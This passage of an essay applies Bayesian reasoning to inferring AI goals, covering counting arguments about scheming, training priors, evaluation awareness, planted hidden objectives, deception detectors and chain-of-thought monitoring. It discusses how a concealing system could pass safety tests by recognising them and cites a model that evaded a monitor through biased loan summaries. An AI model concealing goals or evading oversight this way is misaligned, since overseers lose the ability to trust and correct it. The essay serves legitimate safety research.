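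An observer who can influence events can create situations that help distinguish the candidate goals instead of waiting for them. In the coffee example, swapping the pots would make an agent that always uses the left-hand one switch to tea. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built robots that do something similar. Making pancakes and making muffins both involve mixing batter, so watching someone mix it doesn't show which they are making. The robots steer the person towards "critical decision points", where the best next action depends on the goal. To find these points, they compare the predicted actions for every pair of goals and add up the differences.

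Ghose and colleagues tested a method for inferring people's goals in a cooking task with up to 30 meals and a game of hide-and-seek. They report that the robot identified goals earlier and more accurately than with other methods. But the robot started with a complete list of goals, equal priors, and a set of policies for how people pursue each goal. It also assumed that nobody would change goals partway through. The robot was given the planner too, so it only had to choose among goals whose likelihoods it could calculate.

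More observations help a lot under such conditions, at least if the observer uses them. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave several systems part of a plan and a list of candidate goals, about 14 on average. One system looked for landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a given goal must take. The true goal was among its top choices in 44.8% of cases when it was given a tenth of the actions, and in 98.8% when it was given all of them. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, went from 44.3% to 44.8%, while a newer model, GPT-5.4, went from 47% to 79%. Gusmão and colleagues suggest that models whose results stay flat rely on prior knowledge of such tasks and hardly use the evidence.

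### An experiment with 36 known profiles

With people, we can rarely check an inferred goal against the truth. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, avoided this problem by assigning the goals themselves. They had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters with 36 different profiles in a text-based dungeon game. Each profile combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine "belief systems", which are the moral outlooks from Dungeons & Dragons and range from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil".

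They generated 17,400 episodes, kept 10,338 after filtering, and trained neural networks to identify the profile from what happened in an episode. The networks got the motivation right 98–100% of the time, but the belief system only 34.0% of the time, against 11% for random guessing. Accuracy on the full profile was also 34.0%, because nearly all the errors were about belief systems. Random guessing would be right about the full profile less than 3% of the time.

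The motivations were easy to identify because they lead to different actions in ordinary situations. For example, the game includes a heavy golden idol, which a character seeking wealth should take and a character in a hurry should leave. A few dozen such choices leave little doubt about which motivation a character has.

Characters with different belief systems often take the same action for different reasons. A character may help a stranger out of duty, out of compassion, because a rule requires it, or to maintain balance. In one episode, a lawful good character exposed a corrupt officer. In another, a chaotic evil character reported a cruel warden to the authorities, and this action scored 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the character's profile. The networks did better on evil characters (43.0% on average) than on good ones (30.5%). Starace and Soule suggest this is because betrayal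 has fewer possible explanations than kindness, although they can't rule out that Llama's safety training left recognisable traces when it played a villain.

None of this shows that the belief systems are empirically equivalent. If two of them differ even slightly in how often they lead to some action, enough observations would separate them. Starace and Soule say they can't tell whether the behaviour lacks the missing information or their networks failed to find it. More relevant evidence helped a little. When they raised the share of locations that tested a character's values from 30% to 81%, the accuracy of a simpler type of network rose from 19.2% to 23.0%.

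The near-perfect result for motivations is due in large part to the closed list. Every character had one of the four motivations, the networks had no "none of the above" option, and Starace and Soule had written the encounters and treasures to test the profiles on the list. They also kept only episodes in which the character scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for acting in line with its assigned profile, which removed many of the agents whose behaviour did not match their motivation. The 98–100% result therefore shows that behaviour can distinguish a wealth-seeker from three specific alternatives. A character that collected gold to give it away, or to impress an observer, would probably also have been classified as a wealth-seeker.

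The networks had also learned how one particular model plays its characters. When three other language models played the same 36 profiles, the networks' accuracy without retraining fell to about 60% for motivations and 11% to 22% for belief systems. A judge who didn't know which model was which found Llama 3.3-70B's portrayals just as convincing, but the network classified 99% of Llama's episodes as lawful good.

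### Whether having a goal is an objective matter

Starace and Soule could compare each answer with a profile they had assigned, but for most agents nobody has written down a true answer, and some philosophers doubt that there is one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise a definition on which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it optimises for that goal. They conclude that this definition measures only how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

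The main example is a mouse in a maze that may contain cheese. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good for a cheese-seeker, so even a random walk is perfectly consistent with wanting cheese. If there is cheese and the mouse goes to it, we still don't know whether it wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which makes the calculation intractable in all but small cases.

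Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But two artificial tasks are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the type of classifier may have caused the failure.

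One reply deals with agents that can't affect the outcome. Tom Everitt and colleagues measure a system's abilities, work out the best result it could achieve with them, and compare that with what it actually achieves. An agent that could do better but doesn't is less directed towards the goal than one that does all it can. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this could in principle handle their examples of powerless agents. They also don't object to people using such measures as practical tools if they state their assumptions.

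The best answer to them is that how well a model fits a system is an objective matter. Suppose we move the cheese to the other end of the maze. "Wants cheese" predicts that a mouse that can smell the cheese will change its route, and "always turns left" predicts that it won't. Once we have chosen the candidate goals, the planner and the range of mazes, the mouse's behaviour determines which candidate predicts it best.

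This answer doesn't identify a single true goal for the mouse. "Wants cheese" and "wants to stop being hungry" fit equally well in any maze where cheese is the only food, and we would have to add bread to tell them apart. If we also drop our assumptions about the planner, then in every maze we could build, the behaviour will also fit a mouse that hates cheese and always does the opposite of what it wants.

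## How probable each goal is before an AI system is tested

People train AI systems, so we know far more about how an AI system came to behave as it does than we know about the mouse, and this might help us set the priors. If two goal hypotheses fit the same behaviour, an observer who prefers one has to point to something specific about the agent. For an AI system, the obvious candidate is its training.

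Most current AI systems are neural networks, which compute their outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Developers choose the training data and a way of scoring the outputs. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to improve the score. Developers don't write a goal into the network directly, so if it ends up pursuing one, they have to work out which goal it is.

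### The coin at the end of the level

In a 2022 paper, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "go to the end of the level" fitted the training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, they found that the network had learned to go to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend.

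The likelihood ratio between the two goals stayed at 1 no matter how many training levels the network completed. Someone who assumed that networks learn what their developers intended would have confidently predicted the wrong goal. The goal the network learned depended on which rule this kind of network picks up more easily when trained this way.

We could measure that for a small game. Suppose someone trained a hundred such networks, moved the coin, and found that 95 of them headed for the end of the level. Then 0.95 would be a reasonable prior for the next network, justified in the same way as the infection rates in the blood test. Nobody has a record like this for the most advanced systems, because developers train only a few of each and people dispute what the true goals of those few are. So people have tried to argue for a prior instead of measuring one.

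### Counting goals

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. He calls a system that does this a schemer. In his example, training rewards a system for collecting gold coins within an episode, which is roughly the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. Four kinds of system would do well:

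- one that wants gold coins in that episode
- one that wants something that nearly always comes with the coins, as the end of the level did in CoinRun
- one that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which might want as many paperclips as possible over all time and collects coins now because it expects this to help.

The "counting argument" then runs:

1. The systems that aren't schemers need fairly specific goals to do well in training.
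2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still do well.
3. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Premise 2 holds only if performing well in training is a good way to pursue a long-term goal. The usual argument is that the system performs well so that training won't change its goal, then pursues the goal once it has more freedom. Carlsmith isn't sure this would work. Training might keep changing the goal anyway, or the chance of gaining power might be too small to justify the effort.

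The step from 3 to 4 is even weaker, because it treats training as a random draw from all the systems that score well. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. But if each step of gradient descent can halve the range of possible goals, a hundred steps are enough to cancel those odds, and a large training run may involve more than a million. This requires training to favour non-schemers, so the example shows only that the count could be unimportant.

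The prior probability also depends on what we count. In another example adapted from Carlsmith, a town has ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican, and we want to guess where Bob had dinner. Counting restaurants gives a probability of 10/11 that he ate at a Chinese one, while counting cuisines gives 1/2. If Bob chooses a cuisine first, the number of restaurants may hardly matter. Training might likewise favour or disfavour schemers as a class, however many different goals schemers could have.

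Carlsmith therefore relies on a "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a system to become a high-scoring schemer, so unless we have a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He wouldn't give similar weight to a system that does well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, so the number of goals still has some effect on his judgment. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system of somewhat more than human ability that coherently pursues goals and understands its own situation.

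### A count with a known wrong answer

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to whether neural networks overfit, a question whose answer we know. A network overfits if it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed, so the counting argument implies that training should almost always produce a network that overfits.

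One of their examples is a network that researchers trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^(430,096,561) functions give the right answer to all 992 problems and any answer to the rest. The fraction of these functions that gets even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Yet networks trained on the 992 problems generalise to new ones.

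Networks can overfit, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by deliberately training some to get nearly all the training examples right but fail on new ones. The parameters of these bad networks were usually close to those of good ones. Ordinary gradient descent still found a good one. In the case Belrose and Pope illustrate, that network was right on 98.5% of new examples.

Belrose and Pope blame both counting arguments on the principle of indifference, whose results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A defender might reply that the principle is safe if we apply it only to whatever explains everything else, and that a system's goals explain its behaviour. Belrose and Pope answer that a network learns many habits suited to particular situations, and that people use goals to summarise the resulting behaviour. On this view, goals describe the behaviour rather than explain it, so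 counting goals is no better than counting functions.

The overfitting example is a strong objection to treating training as a random draw. But Belrose and Pope also put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which doesn't follow from refuting an argument for a high prior. Carlsmith replied that we would need to know what property makes training prefer networks that generalise, and whether schemers lack it. Schemers don't obviously lack it, since they pursue the same goal during training and afterwards. If training prefers simplicity, for example, we still need to know whether schemers are simpler than non-schemers.

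### Counting parameters instead

In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, several people argued that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings instead of functions. Gradient descent adjusts parameters, and many settings can produce the same function. Simpler functions have more settings that produce them, so if we count settings, we should expect networks to generalise.

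Suppose a network stores its parameters in 40 bits. A simple function requires particular values for 10 of those bits, and the other 30 can take any values, so 2³⁰ settings of the network produce it. Only 2¹⁰ settings produce a complicated function that requires particular values for 30 bits. A randomly chosen setting would therefore produce the simple function about a million times as often as any one complicated function. But if a billion such complicated functions also fitted the data, together they would have nearly a thousand times as many settings as the simple one.

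Both the number of goals and their complexity therefore matter. One commenter's case for misalignment was that a system that fills in its goal with whatever random bits are in memory has a shorter description than one with the specific goal of being helpful. Another objected that once we weight hypotheses by simplicity, it isn't clear what counting them adds. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

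In the video game CoinRun, putting the coin in random places in only a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make the network pursue it. A huge number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels, and the network didn't learn any of them. This is encouraging, but a network that plays CoinRun is far too limited to scheme. If a system can plan how to do well in training, almost any long-term goal might fit every training example, including those developers added to correct the system.

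Some people think misaligned goals outnumber friendly ones on any reasonable way of counting. In a comment on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, one reader argued that, of all the possible parameter settings of an enormous network, some fraction would produce a superintelligent system, but only a tiny fraction of those systems would be friendly. The post's author replied that, of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs. Yet animals as clever as mice very often have legs, because evolution selected for them. We don't know how hard it is to select for friendliness.

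The comparison seems right that counting the possible goals doesn't establish how probable each one is. But legs help an animal survive, so evolution favoured them. To use the comparison to justify optimism about AI, we would have to show that training favours friendly goals over other goals that score just as well.

### Infinitely many misaligned functions

The philosopher Marcus Arvan reaches a much stronger conclusion in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a 2025 opinion article in Scientific American. He argues that researchers can never reliably establish that a system is aligned, and that trying to is "a fool's errand", because infinitely many misaligned functions fit whatever the system has done so far as well as the aligned one does. For example, a language model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or it might have learned to tell them the truth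 until it gains power over humanity at exactly midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. All the data from before that date fit both functions equally well.

That date has passed, but anyone can write down a later one, as Goodman showed with "grue". So the claim about how many rivals fit the data is true in spirit. (It isn't quite true literally. A network with 1.75 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, to use Arvan's estimate for ChatGPT, has 2^(28 trillion) possible settings, which is a finite number. Nothing important depends on this.)

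"Cannot establish" does not follow from "infinitely many". However often the valve worked, infinitely many hypotheses about a later failure still fitted its record, but their combined prior, not their number, limited the engineer's confidence. Likewise, if a language model's aligned function has a prior of 0.1, its probability can reach 99% when its infinitely many rivals have a combined prior of 0.001, but can never exceed 10% when their combined prior is 0.9.

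Arvan's reasoning would also apply to valves, bridges and people. He suggests that we can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI only as we do from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But infinitely many functions also fit all our observations of how people respond to incentives, including some on which everyone stops responding tomorrow. If we can trust those practices anyway, it must be because we have good reason to give the functions on which people stop responding a low total prior probability.

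With people, we have reasons, including long experience of human nature, to think some goals more probable than others. For AI systems, someone has to give such reasons. Arvan gives a reason to think that the rivals' total prior isn't negligible, which is that a capable system with bad goals would do better to hide them until it had power. Nothing similar is true of emeralds. He also notes that no test has shown how a language model behaves when it actually has power over humanity. Developers are then in the same position as the engineer whose pump stopped at 200 bar, and this is a problem even if there is only one rival.

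### What training selects for

A more useful approach is to ask which goals training would reward. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed one version in December 2025, the behavioral selection model. It treats training as selecting among "cognitive patterns", the parts of a system's thinking that influence what it does. Patterns gain influence if they lead to actions that training reinforces. To predict which patterns will control the system in use, we ask which would contribute most to their own selection.

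Picture a chain of causes. An action leads to a high score, the score causes training to strengthen whatever produced the action, that gives the pattern influence over the system after training, and the influence can be used to gain power in the long term. A pattern can aim at different points along this chain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from an AI safety organisation, describes three families that would all do about as well as possible in training:

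- Fitness-seekers want to have influence after training, or want something that leads to it almost directly, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that influence would let them achieve later, such as long-term power.
- Kludges are mixtures of motives from earlier in the chain, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes one particular test, which add up to high-scoring behaviour.

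There are several kinds of fitness-seeker. One might want a high score for the whole episode, another might care only about the rewards that follow its current action, and a third might want developers to choose it for use, even if that means less reward. If training gives a single reward at the end of each episode, the first two behave identically, because every action then leads to the same reward. They could still differ later, because a system that cares about only one action at a time would find it much harder to plan a takeover.

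Selection plays the role that the likelihood plays in Bayes' rule. The role of the prior belongs to what Redwood Research calls "implicit priors", which are whatever makes training more likely to produce one set of motives than another that scores equally well. Here is the calculation with invented numbers:

| Motives | Implicit prior | Relative success in training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
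| Kludge | 0.03 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fitness-seeking | 0.02 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Scheming | 0.01 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Everything else | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

Training has eliminated 94% of the possibilities, but the odds among the remaining three are the same as before. The last column would be an observer's prior before testing the system, so the observer needs to know the implicit prior too.

A system that wants to do what its developers intend would be in the bottom row if the scoring is flawed, because other systems could score higher by exploiting the flaws. If it did just 0.1% worse in each of 10,000 rounds of selection, and the losses compounded, its odds against a perfect scorer would fall by a factor of about 22,000. Real training may be too imprecise for such small differences to matter. Developers can also reduce the disadvantage, for example by instructing the system during training to exploit the flaws,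 so that an obedient system loses nothing. Redwood Research says this technique, called inoculation prompting, can help a system with aligned motives come close to the best possible score.

The model leaves out some things that may be important. Mallen acknowledged in 2026 that it doesn't cover how a system's motives might change as it reflects on them, and that such changes could be the main cause of what AI systems end up wanting. Systems may also influence one another after training, as people do through culture. Redwood Research expects real systems to have mixtures of motives, and suggests that a fitness-seeker with even a slight interest in long-term power might quietly undermine its developers when it would lose little reward by doing so. The probability that a system is a schemer therefore doesn't capture all the risk from hidden motives.

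### What neural networks learn most easily

Many researchers think the implicit prior favours simplicity in some sense. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that networks learn the broadest patterns in their data first. Small language models, for example, learn which word tends to follow another before they learn longer phrases, and only later learn to match nested brackets.

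They also use a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, to show when a simpler solution can beat a more accurate one. Let u be a simple solution that slightly misses what the developers intended, and v a complicated one that gets it right. After n training examples, a Bayesian learner's odds for the region of parameters around u, against the region around v, are approximately

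log odds = (loss of v − loss of u) × n + (complexity of v − complexity of u) × log n

The loss is the average error per example. The complexity, which the theory calls the local learning coefficient, is low if many nearby settings of the parameters work almost equally well.

Suppose v's loss is lower by 0.01 and its complexity is higher by 20. After 5,000 examples, the first term is −50 and the second is about +170, so the learner strongly favours the simple, wrong solution. After 50,000 examples, the terms are −500 and about +216, so it strongly favours the right one. The preference switches at around 19,800 examples. With less data than that, the developers may get a simplified version of what they asked for.

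The formula also covers solutions that fit the training data equally well, as the two goals in CoinRun did. The first term is then zero, and the second keeps growing in favour of the simpler solution. With a difference in complexity of 1, the odds in its favour are about 1,000 to 1 after a thousand examples and a million to 1 after a million. This is consistent with the rule that evidence can't change the odds between empirically equivalent hypotheses, because the learner is comparing whole regions of parameters. Each new example rules out some settings near each solution, and more near the complicated one. So more training can make a network more likely to learn the simpler of two goals, even though we couldn't tell which it had learned by watching the finished network complete those same tasks.

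These results are about Bayesian learning, and gradient descent doesn't always find the parameters a Bayesian learner would favour. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which the two methods behaved similarly. During training, a network first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a more complicated one that memorised the training data. This supports using the theory as a guide, at least for small networks.

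A preference for simplicity is much harder to apply to goals, because people disagree about which goals are simple. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that human values involve many rules and exceptions, so a shortcut that complies with them on most training examples could be simpler than the values themselves. A schemer might have an even simpler goal, since almost any goal can motivate scheming. But Carlsmith points out that both schemers and non-schemers need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward to do well in training. A schemer avoids only the extra complexity of using one of those concepts as its goal, which may not be much.

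A schemer also has to reason from its long-term goal to the need to perform well, and keep checking whether it's time to stop. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. Redwood Research makes a related argument that if a system's reasoning includes the condition "stop performing well if this no longer serves my goal", and the condition never applies during training, that part of the reasoning might gradually disappear. The system would then seek fitness for its own sake. This argument favours fitness-seekers over schemers, but it's a conjecture about how training works, and nobody has measured this in a schemer.

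Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape, so schemers are less likely if this tendency applies to whole plans of action. But today's language models already respond very differently to small changes in a prompt that alter its meaning, so a subtle sign that matters to the system's goal might not be a small change in the relevant sense.

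Finally, the prior depends on the data as well as the type of network. Belrose and Pope argue that a system trained on examples of people pursuing certain goals will tend to pursue similar ones, which would favour ordinary human motives over a goal such as making paperclips. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note, however, that money, influence and other resources are useful for almost any purpose, and that a system could learn to seek them from the many examples in its data. It could also learn that people often make poor decisions, and begin to sideline them without openly disobeying. Further safety training does change behaviour, but other researchers have found that it's easy to undo, so it may not change the patterns that the network learned most firmly.

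All this gives us reasons to prefer some goal hypotheses to others, but no agreed probabilities. Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% are estimates of slightly different things, since Carlsmith assumes a system that is already goal-directed and aware of its situation. Taken at face value, they correspond to odds of 1 to 3 and 1 to 999 for scheming. Moving from 25% to 0.1% would take evidence 333 times as probable from a non-schemer as from a schemer. Good performance in training can't provide that evidence, because both sides agree that a schemer would perform well too.

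## Which observations tell AI goals apart

Developers can design safety tests that tempt a system to misbehave, so passing them seems like better evidence of its goal than doing well in training. One hypothesis is that the system has the goal its developers intended and always behaves well. The alternative is that it is a concealing system, which has some other goal and behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. A system with the intended goal is certain to pass, so the value of a pass as evidence depends on how often a concealing system would also pass.

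### A hundred clean tests

Imagine a concealing system that recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in all of them. In the 5% it doesn't recognise, it misbehaves half the time. Its chance of a clean result on any one test is

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

One clean result therefore favours the intended goal by 1/0.975, or about 1.03 to 1. If recognising one test doesn't change the chance of recognising another, the probability of 100 clean results under the alternative goal is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 0.08, so together they favour the intended goal by about 12.6 to 1. Another 100 would raise the ratio to about 158 to 1.

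But tests often share a feature, such as a standard format, that lets the system recognise them. In the extreme case, the system recognises either the whole suite of tests or none of it, with a 95% chance of recognising it. Its chance of 100 clean results is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5¹⁰⁰, which is almost exactly 0.95, so the results favour the intended goal by only 1.05 to 1. Running a million more tests from the same suite wouldn't help, just as repeating a blood test doesn't help when its false positives always recur.

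The table also includes an intermediate case of ten separate suites of ten tests each. The last column shows the results when Carlsmith's 25% is used as the prior probability that the system is concealing its goal.

| What the system recognises | Odds for the intended goal from 100 clean results | Probability of concealment, starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Each test separately | 12.6 to 1 | 2.6% |
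| Each suite of ten as a whole | 1.67 to 1 | 17% |
| All 100 tests or none | 1.05 to 1 | 24% |

Making tests harder to recognise helps more than running more of them. If the system recognised only half the tests, each independently, its chance of a clean result on each test would be 0.75, and ten clean results would favour the intended goal by about 18 to 1. Neither helps against a system that waits for a trigger no test can reproduce, for the same reason that the engineer's pump couldn't reveal the valve's hidden defect.

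A single failure is usually much stronger evidence than a clean result. If a system with the intended goal fails one test in a thousand and the original concealing system fails 2.5% of tests, one failure favours concealment by 25 to 1, and it would take about 130 independent clean results to cancel that out. But the system may instead have failed because it was careless, or because it recognised the test and concluded that nothing real was at stake.

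### How well models recognise tests

The 95% in the example was invented. Researchers have tried to measure the real figure in studies of evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 language models and asked each model up to five questions about whether each record came from a test. A record's score was the share of answers that said it did.

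Each model's figure is how often a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. For Google's models, for example, the figure rose from 0.76 to 0.87.

These figures aren't the share of tests that a model recognises. That share also depends on how readily the model labels conversations as tests, since a model that labels everything a test will recognise every test. If the scores for tests and real use followed bell curves of equal width, a model at 0.89 that recognised 95% of tests would also mistake about 46% of real conversations for tests, and a model at 0.76 would mistake about 74%. So a concealing system cautious enough to pass nearly every test would also behave well in much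 of its real work. That would limit the harm it did while it stayed unsure, but would also make it harder to catch.

Li and colleagues treat their measure as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The bound assumes that the models answer honestly. A model that is concealing something might have a reason to pretend not to recognise a test, and nobody has yet ruled this out.

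How often models mention, without being asked, that they are being tested gives a lower bound on how often they recognise a test. According to work that Li and colleagues summarise, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. For the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning made such remarks less than 1% of the time, but this doesn't show that they were unaware of being tested.

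The measurements also depend on details that have little to do with tests. Every model that judged the records rated those produced by Claude models as more like real use, and which model had produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered some results by as much as 0.08, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst models.

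For the calculation above, we would most like to know how much more likely a model is to recognize one test if it recognizes another, and a single figure for each model doesn't show that. Tests from one benchmark usually share a format and style, so treating them as independent would be unwise. It would be safer to count suites that differ in as many ways as the developers can manage.

Researchers can also interfere directly with a model's ability to recognise tests. Several groups have found patterns in models' internal activity that track whether a model classifies its situation as a test, and have shown that strengthening or removing these patterns changes how the model behaves. If a model behaves equally well after researchers suppress its recognition of tests, that favours the hypothesis that it has the intended goal, for the same reason that good behaviour on harder-to-recognise tests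 does. The researchers would have to show that the suppression worked and that any new misbehaviour didn't come from damage to the model.

### Planting a goal and looking for it

We need systems whose goals we already know to measure how often a method finds hidden goals. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a system's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited other errors that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models rather than a few separate habits.

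Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using a mixture of conversations with the model, searches of its training data and analysis of its internal activity. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

From this we can estimate how strongly it would count against a hidden objective if a team with full access searched another model and found nothing. Starting from an even spread over success rates, three successes out of three give a probability of 0.8 that the next search finds a hidden objective if there is one. The search would then miss a hidden objective one time in five, so finding nothing would favour "no hidden objective" by 5 to 1, provided that teams never report an objective that isn't there. This is stronger evidence than a hundred clean results from a suite the system might recognise. But the estimate rests on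 three searches of one model, and a goal that arose by itself in training might be easier or harder to find than one that researchers planted.

It can also be unclear what researchers have planted in a model. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ask whether such a model is deceiving anyone or just has a conditioned reflex. A reflex would be no less dangerous if the trigger appeared in real use, but a method that detects it may not detect a system that works out for itself when to behave well.

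### Testing a lie detector without known lies

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss detectors for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A detector might examine a model's internal activity or ask the model follow-up questions. To find out how reliable a detector is, researchers have to test it on examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that we don't have enough of these.

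Deception can involve different levels of sophistication. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door when it wants to play may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player's bluff is more complicated because it depends on what the player expects an opponent to believe. We could test which of these the dog resembles by watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it whines just the same, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs.

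The same ambiguity affects AI experiments. In one that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided on the loans. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly. To find out, researchers would have to vary the information the model gets about the monitor and see whether its summaries change.

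Researchers often get models to deceive by giving them a fictional role, but a model that plays a liar may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, so a model that contradicts its output elsewhere may be honestly answering a different question.

These problems affect the likelihoods. Suppose a detector fires on 90% of the deceptive examples researchers have collected and 5% of the honest ones. If those rates apply to the system we are worried about, one silence favours honesty by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5 to 1. But suppose there is an even chance that the detector only recognises role-playing and reflexes, and fires on just 5% of strategic deception. The probability of silence from a deceptive system is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.525, and the ratio falls to 1.8 to 1. Repeated silence can never raise the ratio above 2 to 1, because if the detector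 doesn't work on strategic deception, silence is equally probable from honest and deceptive systems.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements a model believes to be false, without asking why it made them, or collect cases of deception from ordinary use. They could also hope that a detector built on simple examples will work on complicated ones. That has often happened elsewhere in machine learning, but they would still need some complicated examples with reliable labels to check it here.

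### What a model represents

Even without a detector for deception, a system's internal activity can show what it believes about its situation, which is often unclear from behaviour alone. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grid mazes towards a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger and more complicated mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to particular layouts.

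In mazes where a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

A model whose only aim was to reach the goal square would have no reason to make mistakes in the direction of the key unless it expected the key to be useful. This model may have expected that, because the instructions explained what keys and doors were for. These results therefore don't show that getting keys was one of its goals, since they have the usual problem that a belief could explain the same behavior.

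Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that estimate particular information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this information. A probe could therefore help explain a wrong turn. If the map puts the goal in the wrong place and the model goes there, the mistake is probably in the map, but if the map is right and the model goes elsewhere, we have more reason to suspect that it has a different goal.

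Finding the intended goal among a model's representations is weak evidence that the model pursues it, because a model that only pretends to have that goal must also represent it to pretend convincingly. An internal signal for "this is a test" would be more useful evidence if it helps determine whether the model behaves well, since a model with the intended goal has no need to use the signal that way.

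### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers, usually with the help of other models, check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. If a system writes that it should follow a rule only because someone is watching, that is strong evidence that it is concealing a different goal. The absence of such statements is stronger evidence for the intended goal the more often a concealing system would make them.

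For example, suppose a concealing system would need to think about hiding something on each of ten tasks. If its written reasoning reveals this 80% of the time, independently on each task, then innocent reasoning on all ten favours the intended goal by nearly ten million to 1. If the rate is 20%, the same record favours it by only about 9 to 1.

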